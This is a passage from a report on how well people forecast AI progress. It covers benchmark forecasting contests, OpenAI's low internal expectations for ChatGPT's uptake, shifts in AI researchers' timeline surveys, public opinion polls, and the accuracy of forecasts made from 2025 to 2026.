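A forecaster who agreed with Metaculus would have 5% in each column. On this basis Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He was ranking his own forecasts, on two tests he had helped to create. Using Metaculus in place of the real results also favours forecasters who think like its users. However, the 2025 scoring, which used the real results, also put the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters on both tests.

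In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that any model would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had reached 50.3% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt attributed this to their not taking Minerva into account, and thought the experts might have done better simply because they heard about it in time. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, and by October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably.

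Metaculus users predicted the following year's progress on MATH well, but they made their forecasts two weeks after Minerva, when the biggest surprise on the benchmark had already happened. Judging further progress after seeing that jump is much easier than predicting the jump.

The comparison changed Steinhardt's low opinion of AI researchers as forecasters, which he had based on informal conversations, because the experts did better than the generalists. He suspected that people who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right, and that experts think harder when they write down a number with a little money involved than they do in casual conversation.

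Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, since two good forecasts could easily be luck. He had expected MATH scores to rise through larger models, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning. Larger models and better step-by-step reasoning contributed, but the record-breaking system had trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva. He had forgotten that larger models would learn from more text in general. He had correctly expected the gain on MMLU to come from better general-purpose models.

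One forecaster who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

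## The launch of ChatGPT: what its makers expected and how others changed their minds

OpenAI's staff had better information than any outside forecaster. By autumn 2022 they could try a finished GPT-4, and they had watched testers use an early version of ChatGPT. Yet most of the employees who guessed how many people would use ChatGPT said between 10,000 and 50,000, far fewer than the million who signed up in the first five days.

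Within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, AI researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for individual tasks only one year earlier on average. Fewer than half of Americans said that AI had progressed faster than they expected.

### A chatbot that OpenAI nearly dropped

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team gave GPT-3.5 a conversational format inspired by WebGPT's. Kahn (2023) reports in Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also wanted to improve its models through trial and error, and that conversations would provide constant feedback on which answers were good.

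Early testers were not enthusiastic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. "None of us were that enamored by it," he said of ChatGPT in a Forbes article that Willison quotes. OpenAI turned to building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. Forbes reported that the company shelved the general chatbot that autumn. It revived the project in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion had helped set off a boom.

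The team also shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists who built ChatGPT, told The Verge that about 10% of them used it every day. Two, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw the daily use as a sign that people would keep using the product, but it came from about five people, all of whom knew someone on the staff. Brockman remembered a group of about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, he said that anyone close to the details could have found some signs of demand, but that there seemed to be none from further away.

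Fedus thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed before. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft developers' conference earlier in 2022, and hardly anyone noticed. In November, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that had produced false research.

Some of the team wanted to wait and launch with GPT-4, or at least with something more polished. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for an early release and made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November. The New York Times reported that other employees feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. Time also says OpenAI hurried because of possible competition, but it cites the same New York Times report. If the report is right, at least some employees thought a chatbot would matter, or they would have had little reason to care who was first.

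OpenAI was also in the middle of raising a large sum from investors. The company told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

### What the staff predicted

In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week (quoted in Willison, 2023), which is the closest thing to a recorded forecast. The highest guess was 100,000. Many employees who had not worked on the launch, including some responsible for safety, did not realise it had happened.

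The Verge describes a poll on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, but somebody suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. This conflicts with The Atlantic's maximum of 100,000, unless there were two polls or the person who suggested a million never placed a bet. Either way, the typical guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and one correct guess among many would be little evidence of foresight.

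Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Taken literally, that means about 100,000 users in five days, which would make him as optimistic as anyone in The Atlantic's account. But he said this after the launch and may have misremembered what he expected.

His posts on the day of the launch are better evidence, because he wrote them before he knew the result. He called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations, but predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". He gave no date or number. He expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language eventually, but his description of ChatGPT as an early demo suggests that he didn't think this release would be the one to persuade them.

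Brockman's account fits this. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022 and that its makers were sure from their first conversations with it that it would change the world. They saw ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, mainly as a test of the computer systems that GPT-4 would need when it came out in March 2023. He said his mistake was not realising that people would love GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff had grown used to the better model and could see only the older one's flaws.

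If Brockman is right, OpenAI expected a breakthrough with the public but got the timing wrong by about four months. Teo reports in *ChatGPT just turned one* that Brockman had said much the same in a November 2023 post, writing that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. But that post also came a year after the launch, and neither account includes a forecast of how many people would use GPT-4.

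Four other members of the team spoke to MIT Technology Review about three months after the launch for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Schulman said he had expected the chatbot to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said people who work with the models every day forget how surprising they are to everyone else. The two remarks suggest that the staff understood what ChatGPT could do but misjudged how outsiders would react.

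OpenAI also seems to have underestimated its future revenue. Kahn saw company documents that forecast $200 million in revenue for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, up from just under $30 million in 2022. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's sales were running at more than $2 billion a year, and The Verge put them at $4 billion in late 2024. Kahn presents the forecast as relying on ChatGPT to attract customers. But the 2022 figure was still a projection in those documents, so OpenAI may have made the forecast before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

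### How many people used it

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. Kahn notes that Facebook took ten months to reach the same number. Within hours of the launch, users in Japan overloaded ChatGPT's servers while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep.

The better-known claim, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, is an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported UBS's conclusion that 100 million people had used ChatGPT in January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. About 13 million people visited on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December.

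Those two figures are compatible only if the average user visited on about four days that month. Thirteen million visitors a day adds up to about 400 million over the month, counting each person once for every day they visited. That would mean 100 million users if each came on four days on average, but only 50 million if the average was eight. Similarweb wrote in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023) that UBS had based its estimate only "in part" on Similarweb's data.

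Around the same time, two people with knowledge of the numbers told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. A site can't have more daily visitors than daily visits, so unless this figure and the figure of 13 million daily visitors cover very different weeks, at least one of them is wrong. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the newspaper's figure much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from people who have installed certain browser extensions.

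His preference seems reasonable, since OpenAI could count its own users. The record for fastest growth is therefore doubtful, but even 30 million users in two months far exceeded the 50,000 or fewer that most of ChatGPT's makers had guessed. Fortune (2023) reported Similarweb's estimate that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% in June 2023, but by December 2024 ChatGPT had 300 million users a week, according to The Verge.

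### What was new about it

Little of the technology was new. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working to make models do what people want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available for almost a year. Software developers could use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Schulman said that ChatGPT and the earlier models performed similarly on standard benchmarks.

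OpenAI had also used ChatGPT's main training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022. The method starts with a language model that can continue almost any text but often doesn't do what the user asked. People compare possible responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. OpenAI then uses their choices to train the model further, so that it becomes more likely to give answers people prefer.

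For ChatGPT, the company added examples of conversation and adjusted the training. Raters favoured a model that asked a follow-up question when a request was unclear and admitted that it was an AI. Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a large positive effect. Users could now correct a bad answer by replying, whereas with earlier models they often had to find the right wording for their request.

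The biggest change was that the general public could easily use the model. OpenAI had not pitched its earlier language models to them. ChatGPT had a text box much like Google's, and anyone who signed up could use it for free. Altman said each interaction cost the company "single-digit cents" in computing. OpenAI was already expecting to lose more than $500 million in 2022, so offering the chatbot free to millions of people was an expensive decision, and nobody could have inferred from a benchmark that the company would make it.

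The launch therefore came close to an experiment on whether use of a model could grow sharply without much gain in its ability. OpenAI released a model that scored about the same as those it already offered, and use grew from a few developers' customers to many millions of people. But the company changed the training, format, price and intended audience all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. When asked what had made ChatGPT spread so quickly, Leike said the team didn't know.

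### What investors had expected

Investors as a group evidently did not fully expect the surge. Fortune reported in July 2023 that the excitement after ChatGPT's launch had sparked a rally in AI shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If enough investors had foreseen higher profits for the companies likely to benefit, their buying would already have raised the share prices.

But the size of the rally doesn't show how much of the surprise was about ChatGPT. By July 2023, investors had also learned about GPT-4 and Microsoft's new deal with OpenAI. Some may have expected better models without knowing which companies would profit from them. Price changes in the days around 30 November 2022 would be more informative than a seven-month total, although they might not capture the launch's effect because OpenAI had played it down.

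Microsoft, which knew OpenAI well, had been more confident than its public investments suggested. Kahn reports that before the January 2023 deal it had invested $2 billion in the company without disclosing it, on top of the $1 billion it announced in 2019. These investments show that Microsoft thought the technology valuable, but not that it expected a free chatbot to make the technology famous.

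### How AI researchers changed their forecasts

ChatGPT launched during NeurIPS, one of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys. The Verge reports that ChatGPT soon became the only thing anyone there could talk about. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues repeated their survey with 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as the year before, and kept the same definition of human-level AI.

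| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of human-level AI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Average change in the date for 32 tasks | n/a | 1.0 year earlier |

The 13-year change in the forecast date for human-level AI followed a change of only one year between 2016 and 2022. The way the team asked the question doesn't seem to explain the larger change, because the wait for an even chance of human-level AI fell by 12 years in both groups of respondents. It fell from 29 years to 17 among those who gave a number of years, and from 46 to 34 among those who gave probabilities. The 17-year gap between the groups didn't change.

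Grace and her colleagues also checked whether the answers had changed because different people were answering, and found no notable effect. They had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, which brought in people from parts of the field that earlier surveys had missed.

The one-year change in the dates for individual tasks looks misleadingly small beside the 13-year change. Researchers had expected most of the tasks within a few years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier without falling in the past. More than a year also passed between the surveys, so if the average date moved one year earlier, the average wait shortened by a little over two years.

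By Alexander's figures, the average expected wait for the 32 tasks was about six years in 2022, so it fell by roughly a third. The expected wait for human-level AI fell by a little over a third, from about 38 years to 24. The comparison is approximate because Alexander's figures seem to cover only the respondents who gave years. If the average wait across all respondents was longer than six years, it shrank by a smaller share. Even so, the one-year figure seems to understate how much researchers changed their minds about individual tasks.

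However, the dates for 11 of the 32 tasks moved later. Respondents were also still inconsistent, expecting all occupations to be automated about 70 years after all tasks. Even after using GPT-4, researchers as a group thought AI would need another 22 years, until around 2045, to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, which now looks far too late.

It is hard to say what changed their minds. ChatGPT's benchmark scores gave them little new information, since models of similar ability had been available for months. Many may have revised their forecasts after talking to a capable model for the first time. But GPT-4, which came out between the two surveys, was a large technical advance that would have justified earlier dates even if nobody had used ChatGPT. Metaculus users, who had already moved their date for general AI sharply after PaLM, reacted less to ChatGPT,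 according to Alexander.

### Experts who said they were surprised

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" that systems like ChatGPT had made. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had long thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He told an interviewer that the accelerating progress had "so completely caught [him] off guard" and that it filled him with a kind of terror.

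Both statements are credible, because experts gain little from admitting that they were wrong, but they are less useful as measures of surprise. Bengio did not say what he had expected or by when. Hofstadter's old forecast was about minds, not chatbots, so he could have been wrong about ChatGPT and still be right that a human-like mind is far away. People who were not surprised also had less reason to say so in public, so surprise looks more common than it was.

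Ajeya Cotra had heard the same from many academics in private. In *Language models surprised us*, which she drafted with Kelsey Piper for Planned Obsolescence in 2023, she wrote that many researchers she spoke to had been surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason, even though they had already tried the free version of ChatGPT. They were surprised by what the models could do, whereas OpenAI was surprised mainly by how many people wanted to use them.

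Cotra concluded that nearly everyone had been surprised, including AI researchers and superforecasters. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, had paid for the 2021 forecasting contest that provided her strongest evidence. It had also funded Steinhardt, who ran the contest, and a research centre run by Dan Hendrycks, the lead creator of MATH and MMLU. She disclosed all of this in her footnotes.

The funding could have influenced which questions the contest asked, but it is no reason to distrust the results, since dozens of people submitted forecasts in advance and other companies' models produced the scores. Cotra's essay also leaves out the contest's robustness test, on which AI did slightly worse than forecasters expected, but this omission is fair in an essay about language models.

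Her verdict holds up well for test scores and for the tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, but her evidence does not cover ChatGPT's popularity. Kokotajlo, who had at least predicted popular chatbots, was more reassured than surprised by the public's reaction. Cotra acknowledged that by mid-2022 researchers had become better at predicting benchmark scores, so "nearly everyone" describes the forecasts made in 2021 better than those made in 2022.

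### What the public thought afterwards

In March 2023, the British polling company Public First asked 2,052 American adults whether AI was developing faster or slower than they had expected. Forty-two per cent said faster, 35% said about as fast as they had expected, and 6% said slower.

Hindsight may have influenced the 35% who said they were not surprised, because nobody had recorded what they expected before the launch. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they foresaw more than most experts did. The same poll found that 27% of Americans had heard of AI only within the past year, so these people are unlikely to have had a view in 2021 of how fast it would improve. The answers also varied little with age, although 51% of adults under 35 had used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of all adults. If people had been judging the technology from experience, their answers might have varied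 more with age.

Other answers suggest that many people had only a vague idea of what AI could do. Twenty-eight per cent believed that human-level AI already existed. Only 54% thought that AI could play chess at a human level, more than 25 years after a computer beat the world champion. People who believe that AI already matches humans at everything have misunderstood ChatGPT, even though it did not surprise them.

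Many Americans who had heard of AI writing did not consider it an advance. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* reports a survey of 11,004 adults from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the launch. Among those who had heard of programs that can write news articles, 45% said this was not an advance for the news media, 28% called it a minor advance and 16% a major one. Other uses of AI impressed people more. Among those who had heard of AI that makes pictures from typed words, 31% called it a major advance for the visual arts, and among those who had heard of AI that predicts protein structures, 59% called it a major advance for medical research.

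These answers suggest that the enthusiasm of ChatGPT's first few million users had not yet spread to the country as a whole, though Pew did the survey before most of the press coverage of it. They don't show that people thought the writing was bad. Pew asked about an advance "for the news media", and a person could be astonished that a computer can write a news story and still think it will make newspapers worse.

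In June 2023, Americans had fairly modest expectations of AI for the next decade. YouGov asked 2,000 adults which of 30 tasks AI would do better than trained professionals within ten years, showing each person half of the list. Translation was the only task that a majority (55%) expected AI to do better. Forty-three per cent expected it to be better at creating software, 16% at therapy and 12% at looking after children.

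The Americans surveyed in 2018 had given human-level AI roughly an even chance of arriving within ten years, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 are unlikely to have made them less optimistic about AI. Some of the difference between the 2018 and YouGov results arises because professionals are harder to beat than the median person, who was the standard in 2018. The rest probably comes from the format of the questions, because respondents in 2018 had to give a percentage for an abstract event, while YouGov asked about familiar jobs one at a time.

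## Why most forecasts missed

No single mistake explains all the missed forecasts. AI researchers expected AI to master language tasks later than it did, Hypermind's forecasters predicted test scores that were too low, and OpenAI's staff underestimated the number of users. People have offered at least six explanations, most of which fit one or two of these errors well and the others badly. Forecasters have since become much better at predicting test scores, but in 2025 they still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

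### A wait that sounds reasonable

Alexander suspects that when AI researchers predict when AI will do a task that sounds hard but possible, they name a wait that sounds right for such a task, regardless of the year. If the wait is six years, someone asked in 2016 says 2022, and someone asked in 2022 says 2028. If AI can first do the task in 2023, the first person looks perceptive and the second foolish, though both reasoned the same way.

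He compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

The median date researchers predicted moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. All 32 dates would have moved six years later if researchers had predicted the same waits in both surveys, and none would have moved if they had kept their original dates. Alexander therefore places the researchers about halfway between the two.

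But few individual dates moved by about three years. In his table, ten moved by between five and six years, as the constant-wait theory predicts. Another eight moved by exactly one year, and in all eight the median wait had dropped from ten years to five. Researchers seem to have been choosing from a short list of round numbers, and for some tasks they had switched to a smaller one.

The habit of forecasting waits of five or ten years caused smaller errors in 2016 because several language tasks were about six years away. By 2022, AI had done those tasks or was months from doing them, so the same forecasts were far too long.

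But researchers also brought three dates forward by 14 to 29 years, for writing a best-selling novel, matching the best Putnam entrants and proving publishable theorems. People repeating a stock answer would not do that. A constant wait would also have moved the forecast for human-level AI from 2061 to 2067, but it moved to 2059. The theory also doesn't explain the Hypermind forecasts, because Steinhardt fixed the dates and asked forecasters to predict the scores.

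### Answers made up on the spot

People may guess a number of years that sounds reasonable because they have never thought about the question. Alexander cites a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He doubts that anyone was confused about the words. He thinks many respondents formed an opinion as they answered, so a friendlier word could sway them. Wording might just as easily sway a researcher who had spent years teaching robot arms to assemble cars and was asked when human-level AI would arrive. That would explain the 77-year gap between the survey's two versions of that question.

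Careless guessing is a good explanation for why the answers were inconsistent, but a weaker one for why so many were too late, since such guesses could just as easily be too early.

More thought didn't solve the problem either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months, written discussions and prizes, and still gave less than a 10% chance to the MATH and MMLU scores that models went on to reach. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three rounds, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), but still disagreed widely. On whether AI would help to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

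### Relying on past rates of change

Superforecasters usually start by asking how often something has happened before, or how fast it has been changing. Dan Mayland describes doing this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. To forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide, he started from the late 2024 share of 0.27% and assumed it would double every year, which gave about 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to the slow work of winning over regulators city by city.

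The method suits technologies that depend on factories and permits. In the 2022 tournament, it would have forecast hydrogen and carbon capture more accurately than the experts, who expected far more progress than there was.

Forecasting from the past record is riskier when that record describes a different process. LEAP also asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In August and September 2025, the median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At a steady rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one solution in the next five is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%, close to the panel's median for 2030.

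That calculation assumes that AI will work at the pace of past mathematicians. Planned Obsolescence reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics within a couple of months in the summer of 2026. Those questions were more obscure than the prize problems, but the results suggest that mathematicians' past pace may be a poor guide to AI's.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland couldn't use the record of past solutions to judge how seriously to take that statement.

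The low forecasts for 2027 are better justified. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. Mayland read the question as requiring the institute's acceptance, so even a proof published in 2026 would come too late to count, and he cut his own figure for 2027 to 2%.

But excessive trust in past rates doesn't explain the miss on MATH. The benchmark was only months old when Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions, so they had almost no record to rely on, and they predicted faster progress than its creators' trend implied. And across all questions scored so far in the 2022 tournament, many participants would have done better by relying more on past rates.

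### Smooth error and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, described a special difficulty in forecasting what language models will be able to do. A scaling law predicts a model's average error across all kinds of text. Any one task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. The paper compares this with the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's.

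Even someone who knew GPT-3's error curve exactly could not have worked out from it when the model would learn to add. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

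In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had measured the ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model scores only if it gets every digit right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 6% to 41% to 81%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic and reported that its progress then looked smooth.

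In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that partial credit for correct digits measures arithmetic ability. For example, 4,237 plus 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 7,000.

Some jumps also appear on a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU. This probability can rise by any amount, but it still rose sharply once the training error fell below a certain level. However, Berti and colleagues describe a study of thousands of published models that found no sudden jump on any of twelve benchmarks.

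A 2026 experiment may reconcile some of these findings. Researchers trained at least 200 small models of each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near a critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A company that trains one very large model sees only one of those outcomes, so its progress can look sudden even if the odds of success have been improving gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

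Forecasters would have had trouble either way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that researchers may find a measure that improves smoothly only after they have seen another one jump, and that people usually care about the one that jumps. Someone who needs a sum done wants the right answer, so a forecaster in 2021 who knew the chance of getting each digit right would still have had to work out the chance of getting the whole answer right.

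Sudden jumps in ability fit the MMLU results fairly well. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Such jumps don't explain the larger miss on MATH, because most of Minerva's gain came from training on extra mathematical text and choosing the most common answer from many attempts. ChatGPT did not require a jump in ability. Unpredictable jumps are also a reason to forecast a wide range of scores, so they don't excuse forecasters who were confident that scores would stay low.

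Ganguli and colleagues also made a point that fits ChatGPT better, that a model's developers may not know what it can do until someone enters the right prompt. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to talk about any subject. Most people likewise discovered GPT-3.5's abilities only when OpenAI offered it through a free chat window.

### What the laboratories kept private

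Outsiders in 2022 lacked some important facts. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, for instance, but had not announced it. This partly excuses the tournament's participants, who submitted their final forecasts in October without knowing how good the best existing model was.

Secrecy does little to explain the misses in the 2021 contest. Google built Minerva on PaLM, a model it introduced six months after the contest's forecasts closed, so there was probably no hidden MATH result at the time. Secrecy also doesn't explain why some researchers in 2022 gave a future date for AI winning at poker, because the result they had missed was public. Kokotajlo had access to private results after he joined OpenAI, but he said they were not the main reason he changed his forecast.

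OpenAI's employees are the best test case because they could use the company's unreleased models. Most of those who guessed the size of ChatGPT's audience still guessed far too low. Their private information helped them judge what the models could do, but not how the public would react, and their familiarity with GPT-4 may even have made their guesses worse.

### Questions nobody asked

Forecasting records cover only the questions that forecasters were asked. Organisers prefer questions that will have a clear answer, such as what score a model will get on a test. A question about how many people will use an unannounced product is much harder to write. AI Impacts told researchers to ignore adoption, Steinhardt asked about test scores and computing power, and the 2022 tournament asked about scores and the cost of training. Most of the people in this report therefore never forecast ChatGPT's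 popularity, and it would be unfair to say they got it wrong.

The surveys have since widened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the adoption and effects of AI as well as its abilities.

Better questions might not have produced better forecasts in 2022, though. OpenAI's staff did ask themselves about users, and it didn't help them. A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest also suggests that how much people will use AI is harder to predict than what it will be able to do. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI test scores for the end of that year and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

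Some of the error arose because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the right figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the right figure would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

The same people who underestimated spending on AI also overestimated the public's concern about it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

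### How forecasts have done since 2023

On test scores, the people who took the 2025 survey did far better than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021.

| Test | What it measures | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
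| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecast was low partly because forecasters wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing good hacking scores for fear of unwelcome attention.

The respondents were less accurate in predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

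This group was unusual. AI Digest recruited most of its members through its newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected human-level AI by 2030. Their success therefore doesn't show that AI researchers in general have improved at forecasting. Their low revenue forecast is more striking because few people expected faster progress than they did.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Their own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. OpenAI's revenue, however, exceeded their forecast of $18 billion a year, reaching about $20 billion.

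The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75% and the median gives 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one subject to dominate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the speed at 70–90%. It left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. It also acknowledged that China had not pooled its AI companies' efforts as the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

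The State of AI Report has often been too early as well. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this prediction wrong, although spending later reached that level. In its own review of its predictions from 2018 to 2024, the report did best on companies and products (75%, counting partly correct predictions as half) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each, based on only four predictions apiece).

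By early 2026 forecasters were again underestimating AI. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra guessed that by December AI would be able to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. The best model could then manage tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed higher in case progress was speeding up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Within two months of her first guess, she thought her allowance for faster progress was much too small, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

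In January, Cotra also made ten predictions about practical tasks. She thought five were about 80% likely to come true by the end of the year and the other five about 20% likely. She reviewed them in August for Planned Obsolescence and concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. It had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

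Her stated probabilities look better than that conclusion suggests. Of the five tasks she considered unlikely, AI had arguably done one, publishable mathematics, which is consistent with a 20% probability. Of the five she considered likely, it had done two and probably a third, with more than four months left. She may have misjudged the speed of progress on some tasks without being badly calibrated overall.

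The LEAP panel had a similar experience when it forecast a stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. This stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

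Superforecasters seem to have changed their approach to AI. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did, but in the 2026 survey they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that standard by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that forecasters still adjust too little. A forecaster who had adjusted enough would be about as likely to overestimate the next model as to underestimate it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how two new models were better than its author expected, and how at least one of their successors then exceeded his revised expectations too.

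Forecasters have also overreacted. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates later during 2025, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's forecast for when a leading company would value an AI more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models now all give earlier dates for general AI than they used to. They treat this agreement as stronger evidence because the methods are independent, but the methods are only partly independent, since the people behind all three react to the same new AI systems. They also warn that too few forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities deserve trust. The 2025 and 2026 results help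 in judging forecasts made a year ahead, but they can't yet show whether anyone is good at predicting AI five or ten years ahead.
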